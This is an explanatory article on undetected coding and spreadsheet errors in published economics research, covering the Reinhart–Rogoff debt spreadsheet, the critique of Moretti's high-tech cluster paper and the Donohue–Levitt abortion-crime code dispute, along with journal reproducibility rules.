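# Undetected errors in the spreadsheets and code behind published economics, and the reproducibility rules that followed

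## How an economic result is computed and where an error can enter

Empirical economics uses data to estimate quantities such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment. Economists compute nearly every number in an empirical paper with software, sometimes in a spreadsheet but more often with a few thousand lines of code in a statistical package such as Stata or R. A coding error is a mistake in a formula or program that makes the computation differ from what the author intended or from what the paper describes. Leading journals have published papers containing such errors. Economists have been re-running one another's published work since the 1980s, and a growing number of journals now require authors to provide their data and code.

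Suppose a government gives firms grants to train their workers, and an economist wants to know whether a grant raises wages a year later. The tax office supplies a payroll file with one row per firm per year, showing the average weekly wage and the number of employees. The ministry supplies a second file with one row per grant. The economist works in the statistics package Stata, as most economists do. Stata appears in 73% of the data supplements filed under the American Economic Association's policy, according to the association's data editor, as quoted by the package's maker (Stata 2020).

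### From raw files to a printed table

The first step is to import the data, and the program has to store each column in some format. This step can corrupt long identification numbers. *Merging data, part 1* (2011), a post on Stata's company blog, uses US Social Security numbers as an example. Stata's shorter number format stores all 63 numbers from 888888865 to 888888927 as 888888896, so people whose numbers fall in that range end up with the same identifier. The same would happen to firms, and nothing on the screen would look odd.

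Next the economist merges the two files, matching rows by firm and year. A firm that won three grants in one year has three rows in the ministry's file, so the merge copies its payroll row three times. Here is one year with five firms:

| Firm | Weekly wage | Grants that year | Rows after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | 0 | 1 |
| B | $520 | 1 | 1 |
| C | $540 | 0 | 1 |
| D | $560 | 1 | 1 |
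| E | $880 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average wage** | **$600 (5 rows)** | | **$680 (7 rows)** |

Every wage in the merged file is correct. The average has still risen by $80, because firm E now counts three times.

Whether Stata reports an error depends on the kind of match the user declares. If the economist had declared a one-to-one merge, Stata would have stopped at firm E with an error message. A one-to-many merge allows the duplicates, so the program continues.

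A many-to-many merge is worse. *Merges and Joins* (2026), a guide by the data editor who enforces the *Journal of Political Economy*'s data and code policy, demonstrates the problem with three employees and three contracts at one firm. Stata pairs the first employee with the first contract, the second with the second, and the third with the third. If the contracts are listed in reverse order, two of the three employees get different ones, yet Stata reports every row as matched both times. R at least prints a warning when both files contain duplicates. Stata's manual, in a passage quoted on the user forum Statalist, calls the many-to-many merge "a bad idea", but the command remains available.

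According to the Stata post, wrongly combined rows are more of a worry than rows that fail to match, because they leave no gaps that would cause trouble later and reveal the error. The post's author had seen such merges discovered so late that researchers had to withdraw results.

Cleaning means dealing with gaps and oddities in the raw data. Many files mark a missing answer with a code such as −99 or −999, as in the practice data for *How can I recode missing values into different categories*, a tutorial from UCLA's research-computing office, OARC. If the economist forgets to convert the codes, the program averages them as if they were real values. A −999 in place of firm E's wage would lower the five-firm average to $224, which anyone would notice. Ten such codes among 10,000 firms would lower an average of $600 by about $1.60, which probably nobody would notice.

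Even after the codes are converted properly, a different mistake is possible. The economist now defines large firms as those with more than 250 employees. Stata ranks a missing value above every actual number, so it counts a firm with no recorded headcount as large. In *Logical expressions and missing values*, on Stata's website, Gould defends this design on the grounds that a command to keep or drop rows must do one or the other with each row, and that allowing a third answer, "unknown", would create inconsistencies elsewhere. Having one rule that users must remember seemed less bad. SAS, another common package, ranks missing values below every number, as UCLA OARC notes, so it would count the same firm as small.

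The study also needs a lag, which is the value of a variable in an earlier period, to put last year's grant beside this year's wage. A common shortcut takes the value from the row above, which works when the rows are sorted by firm and then by year. If an earlier command left the file sorted by year, the row above belongs to a different firm, and firm B's wage ends up beside firm A's grant. The column still looks plausible because it contains zeros and ones.

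A single command runs the regression, which fits an equation in which the wage depends on last year's grant and on other variables, such as firm size and region. The *regression coefficient* on the grant is the estimated wage difference between firms with and without one, holding the other variables fixed. Its *standard error* measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance from one sample to the next. Economists usually call a result *statistically significant* at the 5% level when the size of the coefficient, whether positive or negative, is at least 1.96 times its standard error. If the true effect were zero, chance would produce a ratio that large in about one sample in twenty.

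Earlier mistakes can affect all of these numbers. Suppose the correct data give a coefficient of $15 and a standard error of $10. The ratio is 1.5, so the effect is not significant. If a bad merge has copied every row once, the coefficient stays at $15, but the program treats the copies as additional evidence. The standard error falls to about $7.10, the ratio rises to 2.1, and the grant's effect now appears significant. An economist who tells the program to treat all rows from one firm as a group avoids this particular problem. The regression command also leaves out every row with a missing value in any of the listed variables, as UCLA OARC explains, so adding one variable with many gaps can change which firms the estimate describes.

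Last, the numbers have to be copied into the paper, and an economist who types them by hand may write 51 for 15. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) list transcription errors, coding mistakes and faulty record keeping as reasons why published numbers fail to reproduce. Other economists do the final calculations in a spreadsheet. If the five wages are in cells B2 to B6 and the formula is =AVERAGE(B2:B5), the spreadsheet leaves out firm E and returns $530. A 2010 paper on public debt and growth, by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, became notorious for a range that stopped short in this way.

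### Errors that stop the work and errors that do not

Some mistakes produce a visible error. A misspelt variable name halts a Stata program. In Excel, dividing by an empty cell produces #DIV/0!, and deleting a column that a formula refers to produces #REF!. The author has to fix these errors to get a usable number, so they seldom reach publication.

A silent error produces a plausible number, such as the $680 or $530 average, and no warning. In a few cases, the software gives a hint. Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel* describes a rule that marks formulas that omit neighbouring cells with a small triangle in the corner. The user can dismiss the triangle with a click or switch the rule off, and Microsoft acknowledges that the browser version of Excel has no such rules.

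Authors have to fix errors that stop a program from running, so the errors left in published work are mostly ones that produce a wrong result without any warning. A run that finishes without an error message is therefore very weak evidence that the program computes the right thing.

### Error, choice and fraud

The $530 figure could also have come from a choice of method or from fraud. It would be a choice of method if the economist judged firm E so unlike the rest that it would distort the average, left it out and explained this in the paper. Another economist might disagree, but the computation would still do what the paper describes. It would be fraud to delete firm E because including it made the hoped-for result disappear, and then hide the deletion.

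US research rules make similar distinctions. The National Science Foundation funds all fields of science, and its *45 CFR 689* (2021) defines fabrication as making data up and falsification to include omitting data "such that the research is not accurately represented". It excludes "honest error or differences of opinion" from misconduct. The parallel regulation for health research, from the Office of Research Integrity (2025), requires proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness there means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so untidy code alone does not meet the standard.

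It is hard to tell from a program whether an error was deliberate. A formula that ends at B5 looks the same whether someone chose that cell by accident or on purpose. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) therefore directs investigators to consider whether the mistake is a single occurrence or part of a pattern, whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct the mistake.

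The usual way to tell an error from a choice is to check the paper's own text. If the authors write that they averaged all five firms, $530 is an error, whatever anyone intended. It is harder to tell when the text is vague or doesn't address the point, and the code contains a decision that no reader could have known about.

### Three ways of checking a result

Economists use three terms for checking a result. *Computational reproducibility* means obtaining the published numbers again from the original data and code. *Robustness* means the result survives other reasonable analyses of the same data, for example with different control variables. *Replicability* means it appears again in new data, such as data from a later round of grants. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) divides these further and adds "recreate reproducibility",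 in which the checker works from the paper's description without the original code or without the exact dataset it ran on. Rewriting an analysis from its description, often in different software, is also called recoding.

A reproducible result can still be wrong, because re-running the code repeats the mistake. Anyone who runs the invented study's program will get the $680 reported in the paper, so the paper passes the check. The JPE Data Editor's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that the journal's checks "do not screen for coding errors", or for mismatches between what the paper claims the code does and what it does. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a project led by the Institute for Replication, reports that more than 85% of claims in a set of 110 articles were reproducible, although about a quarter of the articles contained coding errors.

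Robustness checks can also miss the error, since each alternative analysis normally starts from the same merged file. Suppose a sceptic drops firm E from the seven rows. The average falls from $680 to $530, and the sceptic concludes, correctly, that the result depends heavily on one high-paying firm, but misses that the firm was counted three times. New data may give a different answer for many reasons, and a team that reuses the old code will repeat the bad merge. Recoding has the best chance of exposing the error, because a second programmer who starts from the two raw files and a description of the study may well merge the files differently and get $600, a discrepancy that would then need explaining.

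A failure to reproduce a result does not prove that the original analysis was wrong. World Bank staff who run reproducibility checks attribute 70% of the failures they have seen to unstable random processes, most often because the authors had not fixed the starting point of the random-number generator or had not sorted the data. When Stata sorts data, it puts tied rows in random order by default (San Martin 2024), so an unchanged program can give slightly different answers from one run to the next.

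### Who sees the data and code

Often only one person knows the code well, a research assistant or the co-author who manages the data. The other authors may see little more than tables. Referees, the outside experts who advise a journal on whether to publish, work mainly from the manuscript. They "rarely see the underlying data and code", according to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, even though journals routinely ask authors for extra robustness checks.

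The *Journal of Political Economy* asks for the replication package (the archive of data, code and instructions) only after it has conditionally accepted a paper. Advanced PhD students then run the code under the data editor's supervision. If the data are confidential and the authors cannot arrange access, the data editor accepts simulated or scrambled data instead. In that case, the students can confirm that the code runs, but they cannot check the published numbers.

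Readers are the last to check a result, and they depend on the files the authors share. Miske and colleagues randomly sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals, and obtained both data and code for 122. Economics and finance did better than most fields, with data available for 40 of 102 papers. The 110 articles in the Institute for Replication's project came from journals that require sharing, and nearly all had packages with cleaned data and the code for the final results. Only about 30% also included the raw data and the cleaning code. If the grant study's package held only the cleaned data and final code, a reader would see seven rows and might wonder why firm E appears three times. The rounded firm numbers and the misplaced lag would be much harder to detect, because they arose in files and programs that the package leaves out.

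## The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet on public debt and growth

The spreadsheet formula that stopped short came from *Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010), a study of whether countries grow more slowly when their governments owe a lot of money. Reinhart and Rogoff drew on a new archive of debt figures for 44 countries over about 200 years. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, they sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of government debt to gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a year's output). Then they averaged economic growth within each group.

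Growth averaged 4.1% a year when debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% in both middle groups (30–60% and 60–90%), and −0.1% above 90%. Median growth, which extreme values affect less, fell from about 3% in the middle groups to 1.6% above 90%. Reinhart and Rogoff concluded that growth had no clear connection with debt when debt was below 90% of GDP. They described an association and did not claim to have shown that debt causes slow growth.

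The paper came out as a working paper in January 2010 and as six pages in the *American Economic Review*'s Papers and Proceedings issue that May. Stodden (2013) pointed out in *What the Reinhart & Rogoff Debacle Really Shows* that this issue was not peer reviewed. Whether the journal's data policy applied is disputed. Under the American Economic Association's *Previous Data Availability Policy*, in force from 2005 to 2019, the journal was to publish papers only if their data were "readily available to any researcher", and Stodden found no exception for the proceedings. Rogoff (2013) replied in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* that proceedings papers effectively counted as working papers, and that only a handful of the several dozen in that volume had posted data. The policy's wording seems to support Stodden, but if Rogoff's count is right, the journal was not applying the policy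 to these papers.

Politicians quickly took up the 90% figure. George Osborne, soon to become Britain's finance minister, cited the study in a 2010 lecture as evidence that a debt trap loomed at that level, according to Central Banking's *High debt heralds new rate policy*. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a budget plan written by the Republican congressman Paul Ryan that cited the paper as "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% harms growth. The plan cited no other evidence for this claim.

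### A class assignment

Thomas Herndon was a PhD student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, taking an applied econometrics course taught by Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. Every student had to replicate a published paper. Herndon chose Reinhart and Rogoff's and could not reproduce its numbers.

The underlying debt data were public. Econbrowser's *Reinhart and Rogoff defend themselves* (2013) pointed readers to archived copies of Reinhart's web page from October 2010, with spreadsheets to download. But those files did not show which series and years the paper had used, or how it had combined them. Herndon wrote to Reinhart and Rogoff three times to ask. The economist Dean Baker had also sent a request in 2010. Rogoff later confirmed that Reinhart had not answered Baker because she found the tone of his request insulting.

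On 4 April 2013 Reinhart sent Herndon the working spreadsheet and told him to publish whatever he found. Herndon, Ash and Pollin posted a critique eleven days later, and a revised version, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), appeared in a journal that December. It reported that the countries were listed in rows 30 to 49, but the formulas for the postwar averages covered only rows 30 to 44. They therefore omitted Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

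The omission was plainly an error, not a choice of method, because the published paper lists all 20 countries as its sample and mentions Belgium as a source of recent observations with debt above 90%. It also reports 96 observations above that level, while the spreadsheet average used only 71.

### From −0.1% to 2.2%

The critics argued that growth above the 90% line had really averaged 2.2%. Their tables contain enough detail to redo the sum:

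| Country | High-debt years used in 2010 | Growth used in 2010 | High-debt years in full data | Growth in full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0 | – | 5 | 3.8% |
| Belgium | 0 | – | 25 | 2.6% |
| Canada | 0 | – | 5 | 3.0% |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 19 | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 7 | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 11 | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.9% | 5 | 2.6% |
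| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 19 | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% | 4 | −2.0% |
| **Average** | **71 years** | **−0.1%** | **110 years** | **2.2%** |

The seven growth rates used in 2010 add up to −0.5%, and their average rounds to the published −0.1%. New Zealand's rate was miscopied as −7.9% instead of −7.6%, and correcting it brings the average to about zero.

Extending the formula to row 49 adds only Belgium to this group. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% in these years, and the high-debt years of Australia and Canada were missing from the calculation for another reason. Belgium's 2.6% growth raises the average to 0.3%, so the formula error had lowered it by about 0.3 percentage points.

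The other reason was that the calculation left out the years 1946–50 for Australia and Canada and 1946–49 for New Zealand. Australia and Canada had no other high-debt years. New Zealand had one, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Its growth rates in the four missing years were 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%, so including them raises its average to 2.6%. With all the missing years included, average growth across the ten countries is 1.9%.

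The rest of the gap comes from weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged each country's high-debt years and then averaged the countries, so each country counted equally. In their data, New Zealand had one high-debt year, with growth of −7.6%, and Britain had 19, with growth averaging 2.4%. Weighting these two countries equally gives an average of (−7.6 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = −2.6%, while weighting their 20 years equally gives (−7.6 + 19 × 2.4) ÷ 20 = 1.9%. Across all ten countries, weighting each year equally gives 2.2%.

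How much blame each problem deserves depends on the order of the corrections. The table below starts from zero, after the copying mistake, and uses the rounded results that Herndon and colleagues give for each combination:

| Correction | Points added if made first | Points added if made last | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula range | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Excluded years | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
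| Weighting by country | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The excluded years and the weighting distorted the result mostly through their combined effect on New Zealand. Leaving out the country's better years left only 1951, a bad year, and the weighting then gave that year a seventh of the total. Correcting either problem removes most of the distortion. The range error is not the largest cause, regardless of the order in which the errors are corrected.

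### What Reinhart and Rogoff conceded and defended

Reinhart and Rogoff replied within a day. In their first statement, printed in Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error*, they argued that their critics had also found slower growth above 90%. In a fuller reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they accepted the range error without reservation, calling it "a significant lapse on our part", but denied that it changed the paper's central message.

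The same error affected a second table, which gives each country's growth back to 1790, although Reinhart and Rogoff said as part of their defence that this table "does not have the same issues". The table lists growth rates at debt above 90% of GDP for 14 countries, and these average 2.0%. The average printed beneath them is 1.7%, which is the result without Australia, Belgium and Canada. A reader could have found this error in 2010 from the published table, without seeing the spreadsheet. Three weeks after the critique, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) acknowledged in *Errata* that the error affected both the postwar and the long-run figures.

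Reinhart and Rogoff objected most strongly to the charge of "selective exclusion". They said they had only just added the New Zealand figures for the years around the Second World War and had not yet checked them against later data. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), a technical reply accompanying a *New York Times* essay, they added that they had also left out Spain in the 1960s, when debt was low and growth exceeded 6%. Including Spain would have strengthened their result, which counts against the idea that they had picked years to suit the conclusion. However, they had kept the United States for 1946–49, when postwar demobilisation shrank its economy in three of the four years. Herndon and colleagues complained that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained the difference in treatment.

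In their errata, Reinhart and Rogoff described bringing back New Zealand's 1948 and 1949 as "a coding correction", since their summary table had listed those years as included. On the original growth series, that change raises average growth at debt above 90% of GDP from 0.3% to 1.0%, more than correcting the range error did. By their account, then, some of what the critics called selective exclusion was a second coding error. They also offered a version with a different historical series for New Zealand, which puts the boom in 1951 and the slump a year later and raises the average to 2.0%. Neither version restores the missing years for Australia and Canada.

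Reinhart and Rogoff defended their weighting. They said that giving every year equal weight would let a few countries with long spells of high debt, such as Greece and Japan, dominate the result. Rogoff added that growth in one year resembles growth in the next, so 19 years from Britain do not carry 19 times as much information as one year from New Zealand. This is a fair point, and the critics accepted that such an argument was possible, but it doesn't show that 19 years carry no more information than one. A sensible weight probably lies between the two schemes. The choice hardly matters once the missing years are restored, because one scheme gives 1.9% and the other 2.2%.

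Reinhart and Rogoff preferred the newer evidence in *Debt Overhangs*, their 2012 paper with Vincent Reinhart. It examined episodes since the early 1800s in which debt stayed above 90% of GDP for at least five years. Growth in these episodes was more than one percentage point lower than at other times. The average episode lasted 23 years, and Reinhart and Rogoff calculated that growing one point below trend for that long leaves output roughly 25% below trend. Compounding gives nearer 20%. They also argued that such long episodes could not be explained simply by recessions pushing up debt.

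Reinhart and Rogoff's errata added a table for 1955–2012, a period chosen to avoid the upheaval after World War II. Average growth falls from 4.5% in the lowest debt group to 3.1%, 2.2% and 1.4% in the next three. This supports a link between debt and growth, but the decline is gradual, with no unusually large drop at 90%. Some of the decline may also reflect timing. When Herndon and colleagues looked only at 1980–2009, average growth in the four groups was 2.5%, 2.5%, 2.4% and 2.0%.

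Both sides made small errors during the dispute. Reinhart and Rogoff's first statement gave the median for the 30–60% group as 3.9%, but their errata give 3.0%. The critics corrected a table note that left Belgium off the list of countries dropped by the range error, though Belgium was the only one whose omission affected the headline number.

### Pollin's answer

Pollin (2014), in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication of Reinhart and Rogoff*, agreed with Rogoff that there would have been little worth discussing if the spreadsheet error had been the only problem. He wrote that none of the three problems was large alone, but that together they produced a false picture. He argued that a major finding should survive reasonable changes in method, and that this one did not.

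Reinhart and Rogoff had said that they always emphasised the median, which showed growth about one percentage point lower when debt was above 90% of GDP. Pollin replied by citing Reinhart and Rogoff's own errata. In the version with the new series for New Zealand, median growth is 2.9% in the 60–90% group and 2.5% above 90%, a gap of only 0.4 points. The same errata put the medians for the two lowest debt groups at 4.2% and 3.0%, so growth above 90% is still about 0.9 points below the average of the three lower groups. The claim of roughly one point holds on that comparison, but the medians do not support a threshold at 90%, because the largest drop is between the lowest group and the next.

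Pollin also disputed the claim that Reinhart and Rogoff had shared everything needed to check their paper. After posting the critique, he and his colleagues had asked permission to put the working spreadsheet online, and Reinhart had said she and Rogoff would prefer that they did not. In a 2015 addendum, Rogoff responded that Pollin had still not explained why the original critique left out the paper's other estimates, which were close to the critics' own, or the research published since 2010. Pollin attributed both omissions to the narrow scope of the replication and a lack of space. That is reasonable for a class project, but the critique also called for a reassessment of austerity in Europe and the United States, and the wider research was relevant to that.

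The exchange did not settle whether high debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt. A recession raises the ratio of debt to GDP because it cuts tax revenue and shrinks GDP. Mainly Macro (2015), an economics blog, found a rather weak correlation between debt and growth in the later research and no evidence that debt was the cause.

### The paper and austerity

Days after the critique appeared, Krugman (2013) asked in *The Excel Depression* whether a coding error had wrecked the economies of the Western world. Much of Europe was then pursuing austerity, meaning spending cuts and tax rises to reduce government deficits. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper had been prominent. Reinhart testified to committees of both houses of Congress, and the authors' website listed 76 press and broadcast features. Olli Rehn, the European Commission's top economic official, often cited the work.

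The spreadsheet error alone can hardly have mattered. Without it, the paper would have reported average growth of 0.3% instead of −0.1% when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, and every speech that relied on the paper could have stayed the same. The full correction, to 2.2%, would have mattered more because it removes the apparent collapse in growth. But 2.2% is still one percentage point below the critics' figure for the next-lower debt group, and a politician who wanted to cut deficits could have quoted that gap.

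The paper also probably changed few minds. Osborne's lecture drew on the Bank for International Settlements too, for the argument that persistently high debt would hold back growth (TaxPayers' Alliance, *George Osborne's Mais Lecture*). Mother Jones' *The Reinhart/Rogoff Episode Shows Us Why Data Openness is So Important* called the results important but probably not crucial. Reinhart and Rogoff were not campaigning for cuts. They wrote in *Debt, Growth, and Reality* (2013) that their research did not advocate austerity in a deep financial crisis, and both had argued publicly for writing off some debts. Pollin denied having accused them of supporting austerity; he claimed that their findings had lent it significant support.

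The paper gave advocates of austerity a precise number from two eminent economists when many governments were deciding how quickly to cut spending. Politicians cited it in speeches and budget plans, which shows that they found it useful, but not that any government would have spent more without it.

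## Published economics papers whose statistical code was wrong

Anyone who opened the debt spreadsheet could find the range error by clicking on a cell. Mistakes in a statistical program are harder to see because the commands are in one file and the numbers they produce appear only if someone displays them. One well-documented recent example is in a paper about inventors.

American high-tech inventors are concentrated in a few cities. The ten largest clusters hold 77% of the country's inventors in semiconductors, 69% in computer science and 59% in biology. Moretti (2021) asked whether this concentration makes inventors more productive in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, published that October in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. Moretti used US patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to relate the number of patents each inventor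 produced to the size of the inventor's cluster, meaning the number of inventors in the same field and city. The main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, so an inventor in a cluster twice as large produces about 4.8% more patents a year.

The result mattered for housing policy. If large clusters make inventors more productive, cities that block new homes hold back innovation by keeping inventors out. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, used the article as its main evidence for this and hired Michael Wiebe to do a small extension of it. In *Moretti replication published in AER* (Wiebe, 2026), Wiebe describes finding more and more problems as the work went on, ten in all. Wiebe (2026), a comment with the same title as Moretti's article, focuses on two of them.

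Moretti used two methods to test whether the link between cluster size and patents is causal. Promising inventors might move to big clusters just as their careers take off, so he used an event study to address that possibility. A city might also subsidise an industry, which would both attract inventors and pay for research that leads to patents, so he used an instrumental variable to address that.

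### Subtracting the wrong city

An *instrumental variable* isolates changes in cluster size that have nothing to do with local conditions. If Boston subsidises its chip makers, and its chip cluster then grows and its inventors patent more, the subsidy may have caused both. But if a chip company with laboratories in several cities hires inventors in Dallas and Phoenix, it is probably hiring in Boston too, for reasons unrelated to Boston, such as a successful product.

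Moretti's instrument applied this idea by measuring changes in the number of inventors a cluster's firms employed in other cities. The economist uses those changes to predict how much the Boston cluster grew, then checks whether patents follow the predicted growth. Growth from the Boston subsidy doesn't enter the prediction, so it cannot create a false effect.

To get the change from one year to the next, the program subtracts the previous row from the current one. Moretti's data were not sorted by city, so the previous row could belong to a different city, as with the misplaced lag in the grant study. Here are six made-up rows, sorted by year:

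| Year | City | Inventors employed elsewhere | True change | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | A | 100 | – | – |
| 2000 | B | 400 | – | +300 |
| 2001 | A | 110 | +10 | −290 |
| 2001 | B | 420 | +20 | +310 |
| 2002 | A | 125 | +15 | −295 |
| 2002 | B | 410 | −10 | +285 |

The last column contains no year-to-year changes. It mostly reflects that city B's firms employ about 300 more inventors elsewhere than city A's firms do. In 2002 the figure for city B fell by 10, but the program calculates a rise of 285. The second row has no earlier year to subtract, but the program still gives it a number. Stata gives no warning because subtracting one row from another is a valid command.

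When Wiebe calculated the changes within each city, the instrumental-variable estimates were no longer statistically significant. That removes a piece of evidence for a causal effect but doesn't prove that there is none. Instrumental-variable estimates tend to be imprecise because they use only part of the variation in the data, so a real effect of a few percent could easily go undetected.

### An event study that did not isolate the event

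An *event study* lines up inventors by the year they moved to another city and follows their patenting for five years before and after. If inventors who are already becoming more productive choose big clusters, their patenting should start to climb before the move. If the cluster makes them more productive, their patenting should change when they arrive, and most for those whose cluster size changed most.

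Moretti's version used cluster size in every year of the window to estimate the effect in the year of the move. This included years when an inventor stayed put while the cluster around them grew or shrank, so the estimate did not isolate the effect of moving. In an appendix, Wiebe instead takes each mover's average cluster size in the five years after the move and subtracts the average for the five years before. With that measure, moving to a bigger cluster had no detectable effect on patenting.

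Wiebe treats this as a wrong statistical model and the sorting mistake as a coding error. Wiebe also acknowledges that the correction could understate a real effect, because some moves in the patent data may never have happened.

### A different dataset on every run

Early in the work, Wiebe sometimes got different answers from the same program. The cause was a many-to-many merge of inventors with firms. A patent can have several of each, and Stata sorts tied rows at random, so an inventor might be matched with one firm in the first run and another in the second. The same thing happened with patents that belonged to more than one research field.

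The published article contains a sign of this that a referee might have questioned. It gives the main elasticity as 0.0676 in two tables, 0.0669 in another and 0.0662 in the text.

Wiebe assigned each patent to its first-listed firm and its most heavily weighted field, so the code produces the same dataset every time it runs. The elasticity was then 0.0588, about an eighth lower than the published estimate. The basic correlation therefore remains, although a different rule for choosing the firm could change it slightly.

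### Errors in both directions

The table below compares the main results before and after Wiebe's changes. The "before" figures for citations, cluster quarters and lost patents come from Wiebe's re-run of Moretti's method, because the original dataset cannot be recreated exactly.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and cluster size, main elasticity | 0.0676 | 0.0588 |
| Instrumental variable | Supports a causal effect | Not significant |
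| Event study | Patenting rises with a move to a larger cluster | No detectable effect |
| Citations per patent and cluster size | 0.112 | −0.077 |
| Elasticity in the smallest quarter of clusters | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| Elasticity in the largest quarter of clusters | 0.069 | 0.143 |
| Patents lost if all clusters in a field were the same size | 11% | 24% |

Moretti measured the quality of patents by their citations and found that quality rose with cluster size. The program took the logarithm of citations per patent and, because zero has no logarithm, added 0.00001 for uncited patents. The logarithm of 0.00001 is about −11.5 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so an uncited patent scored far below a patent with one citation. The program also divided incorrectly. An inventor with one co-author and ten citations should get credit for five, but the program divided those five by half a patent, which brought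 the figure back to ten.

Correcting only the division lowers the estimate from 0.112 to 0.055. Adding 1 instead of 0.00001, and changing nothing else, changes it to −0.023. Wiebe considers both constants arbitrary and prefers Poisson regression, a method for counts that needs no constant. Poisson regression with the corrected division gives −0.077, which means that patents from larger clusters attract fewer citations each. The reversal therefore comes more from a choice of method than from the coding error, but only someone who read the program could have known that Moretti had made that choice.

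Other mistakes made Moretti's case look weaker than it was. One regression let the effect of cluster size differ between small and large clusters but omitted the terms that let their baseline level of patenting differ too. With those terms included, the effect is seven times as large in the biggest quarter of clusters as in the smallest, and the estimated loss from spreading inventors evenly more than doubles. Counting citations instead of patents lowers that loss again, to between 12% and 24% depending on the version.

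Another error resembles the sorting mistake. To compare an inventor's patents with cluster size in earlier years, the program again used the previous row, but inventors have no row for years without a patent, so the row before 1990 might be 1980. A variable meant to measure cluster size five years earlier sometimes reached back as far as 29 years. The article describes a sample of inventors observed in 11 consecutive years and reports 21,787 observations. Wiebe obtained 56,887 with the posted code, of which only 6,326 fit the article's description. The estimates from this smaller sample are similar but much less precise, and the main one is no longer statistically significant.

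Errors look like honest mistakes when some help an article's argument and others hurt it. But the two major errors here both helped, and without the two tests they affected, the article shows a correlation but offers little evidence of its cause.

### Four and a half years to an accepted comment

Wiebe could start without Moretti's help because the data and code were in a public archive. In July 2023, Wiebe emailed Moretti about the event study but got no reply. Moretti later refereed the comment, and Wiebe found some of the feedback useful but would have liked Coefficient Giving to have it sooner.

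The *American Economic Review* had accepted the comment by March 2026, almost four and a half years after publishing the article. The comment appeared in the July 2026 issue, whose table of contents lists no reply by Moretti. In *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers*, the statistician Andrew Gelman praised the journal for not being defensive and said that criticism almost never appears in the journal that published the original.

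### A control that the program left out

An older dispute concerned a few terms missing from a paper's statistical code. In 2001 John Donohue and Steven Levitt argued in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that the legalisation of abortion in the 1970s explained about half of the fall in American crime in the 1990s. They proposed that legal abortion reduced both the number of young people and the number of unwanted children, who might be more likely to commit crimes later.

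Most of the tests in "The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime" compared states. States with higher abortion rates later saw larger falls in crime, but states such as New York and Utah also differ in many other ways. The paper's last table was supposed to solve this problem by comparing people of different ages in the same state and year. If New York hired more police in 1994, for example, arrests of both 17-year-olds and 20-year-olds might change, and a separate control for New York in 1994 would remove the change they shared. That would leave the difference between the two age groups, whose mothers had faced different chances of ending an unwanted pregnancy.

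The program omitted these state-by-year controls. Christopher Foote, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, and Christopher Goetz, then a research assistant there, discovered the omission and reported in *Testing Economic Hypotheses with State-Level Data* (Foote and Goetz, 2005) that Donohue and Levitt had run a different test from the one they described. Foote and Goetz could discover this because Donohue and Levitt had put their data and programs on the internet, whereas someone who had only the article would have had no reason to doubt that the controls were there.

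The published comment, *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime* (Foote and Goetz, 2008), first reproduces the original coefficients of −0.025 for property crime and −0.028 for violent crime. Adding the missing controls cuts both by more than half. Foote and Goetz then replace the total number of arrests in each age group with arrests per person, and the effect falls to roughly zero.

Only the first change corrects a coding error. Donohue and Levitt had said openly that they used total arrests because no reliable population figures existed for single years of age. Foote and Goetz pointed out that the Census Bureau has produced such figures for every year since 1980. They had good reason to prefer arrests per person, since a larger age group will normally have more arrests even if its members are no more inclined to crime. But this is a disagreement about method that a reader could have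 raised in 2001 without seeing the program.

In their reply, *Measurement Error, Legalized Abortion, and the Decline in Crime* (2008), Donohue and Levitt thanked their critics for finding the omission. They maintained that correcting it made the estimates smaller but did not change their sign or statistical significance. They also built a better measure of abortion, which accounted for women who travelled to another state and for families who moved. They had argued in 2006 that the evidence with this measure was at least as strong as before.

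Foote and Goetz tried the new measure with arrests per person. The property-crime coefficient was 0.001, or effectively zero. The violent-crime coefficient was −0.021, not far from the original, but its significance depended on how the standard error was calculated. Donohue and Levitt's method treated different age groups in a state as independent of one another. Foote and Goetz allowed all observations from a state to be related, which raised the standard error by about 75% and left the coefficient 1.5 times as large as its standard error.

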